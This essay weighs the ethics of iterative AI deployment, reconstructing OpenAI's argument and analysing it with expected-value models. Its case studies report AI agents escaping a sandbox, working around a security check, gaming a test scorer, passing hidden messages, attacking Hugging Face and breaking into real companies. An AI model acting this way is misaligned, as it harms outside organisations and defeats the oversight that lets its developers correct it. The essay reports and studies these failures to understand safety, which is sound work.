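# The ethics of accepting limited harm from AI systems in order to learn how to make them safe

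## What is the argument for learning from AI failures while they are still small?

Companies test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, but the systems still fail afterwards in ways the tests did not reveal. One response is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in successive steps and using what the developer observes in use to make the next ones safer. Its supporters see early failures as a source of knowledge that will be useful once AI is more powerful. But some of those failures hurt people, including third parties who neither built the system nor chose to use it. Whether a developer may accept that harm to gain the knowledge is an ethical question as well as an engineering one.

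Much of the knowledge concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour follow the intended goals and values. A misaligned assistant asked to tidy a user's calendar might also delete other people's meetings, or mislead the user about what it did. OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, applies the term misalignment to everything from unintended side effects of a user's request to an AI undermining human control.

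Bounded harm is real harm of limited size from which society as a whole can recover, though individual victims may not. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, after which no correction is possible. OpenAI uses a similar scale, which runs from risks to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A painful setback for humanity counts as bounded if humanity recovers, but it is not small, so an argument for tolerating small failures does not automatically apply to it.

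### How OpenAI came to the argument

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that this worry was misplaced and that the episode led the company to iterative deployment.

The first detailed case for the method is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). By then, outside developers had been building on GPT-3, the much stronger successor to GPT-2, for nearly two years. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it also found and stopped hundreds of people attempting other misuses, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. Because past influence operations had relied on long articles, OpenAI capped the length of the text its model would produce. A pilot study then showed that the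 caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. The claim at this stage was modest, since it concerned misuse of fairly weak models and OpenAI proposed to learn from private trials and small groups of users before releasing anything widely.

A year later OpenAI applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argued for deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. People could then work out collectively what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

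This argument depends on a view of how AI progresses, which OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next, so the way to make the next one safe is to study the current one in use. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead arrived in one jump, we could learn little about it from today's systems. Their only use would be as practice, which would mean handling each with far more caution than its abilities warrant. OpenAI gives its treatment of GPT-2 as an example. It observes that people who already expected a single jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

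OpenAI has since applied the same argument to more capable systems. Altman wrote in April 2026 that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, which takes time. He added that OpenAI did not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats the argument after limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened its safeguards before restoring access.

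The boldest version of this argument comes from a report of Sam Altman's remarks at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had by then broken into several organisations' computers. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report, Altman called these incidents learning experiences and described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe. IT之家's *奥特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展* reports a weaker claim, that real-world testing is one important way to understand the risks. The stronger claim leaves the developer no gentler alternative to consider, but under the weaker one, each release needs a reason why a less harmful method would not have taught the same thing.

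It is unclear whether OpenAI's rivals reason this way. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that there was "a lot of daylight" between his company and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* reports that he contrasted broad public access with a single laboratory holding the technology and handing out its benefits. This is a competitor's description of Anthropic's position. Anthropic replied that its regulatory proposals concern only the most advanced models, according to Vesti.bg's *Светът трябва да приеме, че ще се случват и лоши неща*, a longer account in Bulgarian. The two companies' policies have also moved closer together, with OpenAI backing stricter state laws and Altman endorsing a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the most advanced development. Their dispute is about access and regulation, so it does not establish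 whether Anthropic thinks failures in use make later systems safer. Google DeepMind, another leading developer, is not involved in the dispute, and its reasoning cannot be inferred from OpenAI's statements.

### The argument in five premises

Together, OpenAI's statements amount to roughly the following argument. The numbering is a reconstruction, and the company mostly leaves the last premise implicit.

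1. Real use reveals failures that tests before release miss.
2. While systems are still weak, the harm from those failures stays bounded.
3. The lessons carry over to stronger systems, and developers act on them.
4. Without those lessons, a later failure would be worse.
5. It is permissible to impose the bounded harm for this purpose.

If all five premises hold, it is permissible for a developer to release weak systems in steps even though some of their failures will hurt people. The first four premises are empirical, so evidence can count for or against them, but the fifth is a moral claim that evidence alone can't settle. Someone could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion, just as someone can agree that an experiment on unwilling subjects would produce valuable knowledge and still oppose running it.

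Premise 1 is a comparison, and its strength depends on the type of failure. The case is good for misuse, because it is hard to simulate in a laboratory what strangers will want from a system, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. The case for exposing the public is weaker when the failure lies in the model's own behaviour. The failures that OpenAI reported in July 2026 support the claim that use reveals what tests miss, but they surfaced during limited internal use rather than public release. Strictly, the premise supports only the smallest exposure that would reveal the failure.

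Whether premise 2 holds depends on when it is applied. OpenAI described the stakes as relatively low in 2023. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman says that more capable models will have to be deployed "even more iteratively", with closer monitoring of how people use them. Smaller steps make a new fault easier to trace, because less changes between releases. But they limit only how much is new in each release, not how powerful the system is, and a small step from a dangerous system leads to another dangerous system. OpenAI's answer is to restrict access when the risk becomes unacceptable, by testing in secure settings, limiting a system to trusted users, or releasing technologies that the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

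David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, thinks AI failures are already too large for this approach. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in the Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over", as CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports. He can hold this view and still accept that deployment taught useful things in 2022. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, but Altman has conceded part of Robinson's argument. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes him calling for "more caution, not less caution" at the DealBook Summit and warning that it would be "very bad" for the industry to treat the next four years like the last four.

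Premise 3 claims both that developers will act on the lessons of earlier failures and that those lessons will apply to the next system. Either claim can be false on its own. A developer may ignore a relevant lesson because a launch is due, or may act on it diligently and find that the next system fails differently. The first problem is organisational, while the second depends on whether progress is continuous. OpenAI is cautious on this second point, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

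Premise 4 is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the lessons had never been learned. It also assumes that someone will build the stronger system on roughly the same schedule. If developers could wait for slower research to supply the same knowledge, they could avoid the worse failure without the smaller ones. In 2023 OpenAI judged it neither possible nor desirable to stop the development of AGI forever. That leaves room for a delay, and OpenAI favoured slowing down at critical junctures in the same statement.

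### Reasons for early release that have nothing to do with learning

OpenAI gives three aims for iterative deployment. One is to improve its understanding of safety. Another is to give society time to adapt, because a gradual transition lets people see what AI does, lets the economy adjust and lets governments write rules before the most powerful systems exist. The third is to give people systems they find useful.

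The appeal to usefulness can justify a release without the other two appeals. In the Politico interview, Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse if it required control by a single laboratory, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. He doesn't mention learning here, and the argument would hold even if nobody learned anything from the accidents. Societies accept cars on the same kind of reasoning. Altman does not extend the argument to "the really catastrophic risks", as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. In Vesti.bg's account, these include a serious loss of control over AI.

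The three reasons also support different kinds of release. A developer that wants to learn about failures needs enough users for failures to appear, close monitoring, and a willingness to stop once it has learned what it needs. One that wants to give people time to adapt should release widely but slowly. One that wants its system to be useful has reason to release it widely as soon as the expected good exceeds the expected harm, whether or not it monitors the results. A company that cites learning should therefore be able to say what it wanted to find out and what it changed afterwards. If it cannot, the release may still be justified by its benefits, but then the people who were harmed can ask whether they received any of those benefits.

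### Five acts that the debate runs together

Critics sometimes accuse developers of harming people in order to learn, and developers answer that they try to prevent harm, but both sides often use "harm" for several different acts. Suppose a company is about to release an agent that pays household bills, and its tests suggest that the agent will occasionally send money to the wrong account.

The company foresees harm if it knows that some households will lose money. Foreseeing harm is not wrong in itself, since an outside critic may foresee the same losses. Robinson implies that a company using iterative deployment has this kind of foresight when he writes that the method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Altman admits the same thing more mildly in *Our principles*, where he writes that "we will not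 get everything right".

When the company releases the agent, it exposes other people to a risk of harm. When enough people are exposed, that risk is hard to distinguish from a known outcome. If each of a million households faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong payment, the risk to any one household is slight, but the company should expect about ten wrong payments.

A company declines to prevent harm if it could require the customer's approval for every payment but doesn't because that would make the product tiresome. Altman does the same when he rejects a world without scams or hacks. He foresees the harm but thinks the measures needed to prevent it aren't worth their drawbacks. However, the phrase "declines to prevent" can understate a developer's responsibility, because the company's own product sends the money to the wrong place, whereas a bystander who declines to prevent a theft had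 no part in it.

If the wrong payments happen and engineers study them to correct the agent, they are using harm that has already occurred. That is hard to fault, since ignoring the evidence would be worse. Altman's description of the break-ins as learning experiences applies to this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that taking the risk was right, just as learning a great deal from a crash doesn't justify reckless driving.

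Causing harm on purpose would mean releasing the agent so that payments go wrong, whether to study the results or to alarm the public. This differs from the other four because the plan would fail if nobody were hurt. A developer practising iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it would be pleased with a year without injuries. OpenAI's public statements also suggest that it wants to avoid harm. Altman accepts a duty to minimise local harms as well as catastrophic ones, and to err on the side of caution under uncertainty. He told Fortune that "it all shouldn't happen" when speaking of his company's recent incidents, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, and he called even a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable.

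Accepting harm in order to learn is still closer to deliberate harm than accepting it for a product's benefits. A company that releases a product to find out how it fails needs the failures for its purpose, which is not true of a company that releases a product because it is useful. In practice, learning differs from deliberate harm because a company can learn from a failure before it injures anyone. Some of what OpenAI had learned about misuse by 2022 came from people it had detected and stopped. In the example, the company could hold each payment for a day and check it before the money moved. It would still discover most of the agent's errors, and far fewer households would be harmed.

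## What have real failures taught developers, and at what cost?

To learn from a failure before it injures anyone, a company has to notice the warning and act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT even though some of its testers had noticed something odd about it.

### The update that flattered its users

The new version was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it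 began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

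The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the experts who try out each model reported that it "felt" slightly off, while a small number of users who were given the update liked it. OpenAI launched it despite the experts' concerns and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

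That small trial involved real users, but its results wrongly favored the update because people tend to enjoy flattery. Real use exposes a failure only if the developer measures something that the failure makes worse, and OpenAI was measuring approval, which this failure improved. It would have been much cheaper and more effective to write a few hundred conversations in which someone proposes a bad idea and count how often the model agrees. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its launch process after it withdrew the update.

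It's hard to establish who suffered. In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI gives no count of injured users, though it acknowledges that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article that cites Bloomberg, reports that a user testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who was really ill could have received the same answer, and probably nobody would have recorded it.

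Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the first figure comes to over a million people a week, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports, and the second to about 560,000.

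These are counts of people who showed signs of distress, which ChatGPT may not have caused. Some of them may have found the conversation helpful. The estimates are also unreliable, because even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare condition. Suppose 700 people in a million show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they link to ChatGPT, but percentages like these can't establish what happened in any one case.

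OpenAI did change its practice. It promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to announce even small updates, and to sometimes test new versions on volunteers first. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes how, by September 2025, the company was sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower models that follow its safety guidelines more consistently. In October it estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave undesired answers 65% to 80% less often across several mental-health topics. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

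OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and ran the measurements, so this is progress by its own standard, but it is the kind of progress that iterative deployment is meant to produce. The delay is harder to defend, because OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance when it launched the April update but added it to its standard safety tests only in October.

### A persistent model, kept in-house

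The case of the model that OpenAI paused during limited internal use better supports learning in steps. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI found that it often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user.

In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment it was supposed to stay in, and then followed the project's instructions. In another task, it looked for other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and wrote openly that it was doing so. Each step could look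 acceptable on its own, which was a problem for safeguards that approve or block one action at a time.

This failure harmed almost nobody outside OpenAI. The company quickly closed the public posting, but other participants in the project had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The participants presumably welcomed the help. Still, the posting was a small leak from a trial that OpenAI had meant to keep internal.

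OpenAI then turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

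That result is encouraging but narrow. OpenAI published no figures for how much more the safeguards caught. A replay doesn't reproduce the model's original behaviour exactly, as OpenAI notes, so chance could account for some of the difference. The company had also designed the safeguards around these same failures, so the replay is evidence that it had dealt with the problems it knew about, but little evidence that it could handle unfamiliar ones. The label "low severity" also needs care, because one of the actions the safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

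Limited internal use already did little harm, but longer tests might have revealed at least one failure, the GitHub posting, without any deployment. The posting happened during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation, and the older tests had been too short to give a persistent model time to misbehave.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. On the same day, its investigators worked out that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

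### The attack on Hugging Face

During ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

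OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

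Many of the agents were stuck on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. The agents could not succeed honestly, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. But they were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not make, so the attack could not have improved their results.

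The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Safeguards in leading commercial AI models blocked its attempt to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to use an openly available model instead.

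Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems three days later. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI publicly acknowledged responsibility on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

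OpenAI had earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task it could not complete without internet access. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same activity, and the on-call staff let the test continue. The agents then overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within days. The people leading the repair did not know what the team had seen in May, or understand why the messages mattered.

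Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have stopped the attack. OpenAI was already doing this for many models in training and for most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring in light of the incident. But the agents discussed their plans so openly that there was plenty of evidence for even a cruder monitor to detect.

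Most of the evidence on how OpenAI handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and that OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues are therefore a good independent source on what the agents did, but they can't confirm why nobody stopped the agents sooner. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with access to staff, models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

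### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been looking for a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environment.

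In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the target as real, but it carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took and used. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

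The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify the three victims on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them when it published its findings three days later, and the other two had noticed nothing. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the delay in detection at roughly three months and observed that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

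The delay is partly explained by Anthropic usually reviewing only a sample of the records after a test. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it eventually examined. Checking a random one in every hundred runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six. Checking that the test environment was really offline would have taken far less work than reading more records. Anthropic acknowledges that such a check, along with live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

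On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation would not have helped, because the access was intentional and much depended on the model's own restraint, which failed.

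These incidents show that testing a model can be riskier than releasing it, because developers often switch safeguards off during tests to find out what the model can do. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. The organisations that the agents attacked had not chosen to take part in these tests, and most could not have known the tests existed.

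### The pauses that followed

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alert might have ended differently under that rule if the monitor had rated it that serious.

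Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the day its review found the first suspicious records. It paused riskier forms of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. It added a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and ends the task. It also asked outside testers to give models orders, such as not to access the internet, instead of telling them they have no access, because an order still applies when the environment is set up wrongly.

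Anthropic had already tried to fix one likely cause. When a training task is broken or easy to cheat on, the model can earn a high score by cheating, and training strengthens that habit. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also launched a company-wide effort to improve security, but says it overlooked tests in that effort, especially those run by outside partners.

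### Did anyone have to be hurt?

Some lessons about ChatGPT did require a very large number of users. If 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, a trial of a thousand people would on average include fewer than one of them. OpenAI also says that users had started asking for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen much of a year earlier, and no test could have measured that change before it happened. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental-health tests around cases in which its existing models were falling short. But OpenAI could have learned all this from the version of GPT-4o that people were already using, without giving them a more flattering one.

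Limited use was enough to show how a persistent model behaves, and simulation can teach some of the same lessons with even less risk. After the incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, then placed it in simulated scenarios where another AI system faked the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outsiders. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment put no third party at risk and supported Anthropic's suspicion that rewarding cheating in training can lead to reckless behaviour elsewhere.

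A defender of learning from real failures could reply that Anthropic modelled those scenarios partly on the summer's incidents. Before July, few people would have thought to simulate hundreds of agents organising an attack together. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators says she was surprised by what she found. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Based directly on the failures, it has since added a test with a broken setup and no permitted solution.

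The reply has some merit, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face had to be attacked. OpenAI's agents were already sharing messages and reaching the internet in May, and the company could have studied their cooperation then, inside its own systems. AI researchers had also known for years that models may cheat when cheating earns a reward. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a decade-old example of a game-playing agent that collected points instead of finishing a boat race. Anthropic blames its incidents on reckless pursuit of a narrow task and reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and it had described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

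In both of its failures, OpenAI lacked a reliable way to ensure that warnings from its own staff influenced decisions. In 2025 the company gave good metrics more weight than its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, and in 2026 a team's observations did not reach the people deciding whether to restart a test. OpenAI had drawn the right lesson about model behaviour after the first failure, but it had not fixed this problem by the second. The warnings do look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Staff on call see many alerts that come to nothing, and the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had not identified flattery as the problem.

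The attack on Hugging Face clearly created urgency. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", a harmful event short of catastrophe that makes people take the larger danger seriously. OpenAI paused training for a long time after the attack, whereas the signs in May had not led it to stop even a test. Anthropic had held the records of its own first break-in since April, and once another company's failure gave it a reason to look, it found all three cases within two days.

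## When do the lessons outweigh the harm?

Decision theorists measure the worth of a test by its value of information, which is how much its results are expected to improve later decisions. Even striking evidence has no value in this sense if nobody acts on it. The records of Anthropic's first break-in, for example, were useless until somebody noticed what was in them.

Suppose a company is about to launch an agent that pays household bills. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that would cost customers $10 million, and it weighs that loss as heavily as its own. A redesign would remove the fault but cost $2 million. If the company has to decide now, it should launch without the redesign, because the expected loss from the fault is $1 million and the redesign costs twice that.

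If the company has a test that always detects the fault, it has a 90% chance of launching safely without a redesign and a 10% chance of having to pay for one. The test lowers the expected cost from $1 million to $200,000, so it is worth up to $800,000.

The same test is worth nothing if the company will launch on schedule whatever the result. It is also worth nothing if the redesign costs $12 million, because the company would then do better to launch the agent even if it knew the agent was faulty. A test can also leave a company worse off if the company misreads the result, as OpenAI did when a small trial made its flattering update look popular.

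Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, extend this reasoning to tests that can themselves hurt people. They score each test a team could run as follows:

utility = expected information gain − expected ethical harm − expected cost

The team should pick the test with the highest score. Ethical harm is a weighted sum of harms such as lost privacy or unfair treatment, with weights that reflect the priorities of the team or a regulator. In a refined version, Gupta and colleagues replace information gain with the benefit of the best action the team could take after seeing the result, compared with taking no action. A lesson that changes no decision then adds nothing to the score, but the harm done to obtain it still counts in full.

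Every term in the score is a forecast that can be badly wrong. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests before releasing its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and hoped that a larger group of users would help improve the bot. It had to withdraw Tay within 24 hours because the bot was producing offensive words and images through a weakness the tests had missed. Gupta and colleagues also warn of "wishful thinking", where developers play down the immediate harm of a test because they expect vague long-term benefits. A developer that profits from the release has an extra reason to make that mistake.

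### A condition for release

Gupta and colleagues mostly have ordinary products in mind. The argument for iterative deployment also involves a catastrophe, which the lesson might prevent but which the release might conceivably cause. Once both possibilities are included, releasing a system is better than not releasing it if

B + q·t·D·L > H + e·L

where

- B is the release's other benefits, such as its usefulness;
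- q is the chance that the developer notices the failure and acts on it;
- t is the chance that the lesson carries over to stronger systems;
- D is the cut in the probability of catastrophe if both of those things happen;
- L is the loss in a catastrophe;
- H is the expected bounded harm;
- e is the chance that the harm is not bounded after all.

This example uses invented numbers and measures gains and harms in lives. Suppose B is zero, so that only learning can justify the release, and the release will kill 50 people. Let L be 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and let q be 0.5, t be 0.2 and D be one in a million. The expected gain from learning is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.000001 × 8 billion, or 800 lives. If e is zero, the release saves 16 expected lives for each person it kills.

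The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example, with e = 0 | 800 | 50 |
| The developer never acts on the failure (q = 0) | 0 | 50 |
| The lesson has a 1% chance of carrying over (t = 0.01) | 40 | 50 |
| The lesson cuts the risk by one in 100 million (D) | 8 | 50 |
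| The release has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe (e) | 800 | 850 |

The last row is the most troubling because an e of one in ten million, far too small for anyone to notice, is enough to cancel the whole gain. A developer can't dismiss e just because a catastrophe from the current model seems very unlikely, since the gain from learning is also a very small probability multiplied by a very large loss.

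Some people would make L much larger by counting the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing. This makes preventing a catastrophe more important, but it doesn't by itself favour release or restraint, because L appears on both sides of the condition. As L grows, B and H matter less and less, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether one tiny probability, q·t·D, is greater than another, e.

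A low average can also hide a terrible worst case. Gupta and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which looks at the whole range of possible outcomes when it assesses a power plant and requires wider safety margins where uncertainty is large. An AI developer could similarly set a ceiling on e that no expected benefit can override. The condition has no such ceiling. It also treats lives saved and lives lost as interchangeable, which is morally contested.

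D is also a comparison with what would have happened without the release. It measures how much safer this release makes the world, so it excludes anything the developer would have learned in time by other means. If the release also speeds up the race to build stronger systems, the extra danger must be subtracted from D, which could make D negative.

### Comparing a release with a smaller test

Now suppose the developer has a third option, a limited test with a small group of users that yields 95% of the lesson for 1% of the harm. In expectation, the limited test saves 760 lives and causes half a death, while going straight to wide release saves 800 lives and causes 50 deaths. Wide release therefore saves 40 more lives but causes 49.5 more deaths, so if learning is the only reason to release, the developer should stop at the limited test.

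A developer that reports only the totals, 800 against 50, hides the fact that almost all of the gain comes from the first 1% of the harm.

The 95% figure is invented, like the others, and the result depends on it. If the limited test yielded only 90% of the lesson, wide release would add 80 expected lives for the same 49.5 deaths and would be the better option. The two options break even when the limited test yields about 94%. But wide release may also increase e, and an increase of one in 200 million would cancel a gain of 40 expected lives.

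The order of the steps also matters. A developer that runs the limited test first can fix the problems it finds before anyone else uses the system, which lowers H for every later step. For example, when Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa in July 2026, it said that only its employees would ride at first. That limits the risk to passengers, but other people on those streets are exposed from the first day.

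### How many uses does it take to see a failure?

How much a limited test reveals depends on how rare the failure is. If a system fails in a proportion r of its uses, a single use goes right with probability 1 − r, and n independent uses all go right with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 30,000 uses. By then the developer should expect about three failures. If the developer releases the system for 100 million uses, it should expect about 10,000 failures.

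The first few failures show the developer that a problem exists. The developer may need dozens more to find the cause and test a repair, but not thousands. Learning can therefore justify a small release, but the developer has to justify any wider release by the system's benefits. For comparison, 30,000 people were about 0.006% of ChatGPT's weekly users when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter them.

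The calculation assumes that someone recognises a failure when it happens. If staff recognise only one failure in a hundred, they need about 3 million uses, and about 300 people will experience the failure before anyone identifies it. With better monitoring, staff can identify it after far fewer people have been exposed. Who the users are also matters, because 30,000 software engineers may never ask the questions that reveal how a chatbot treats someone who is ill.

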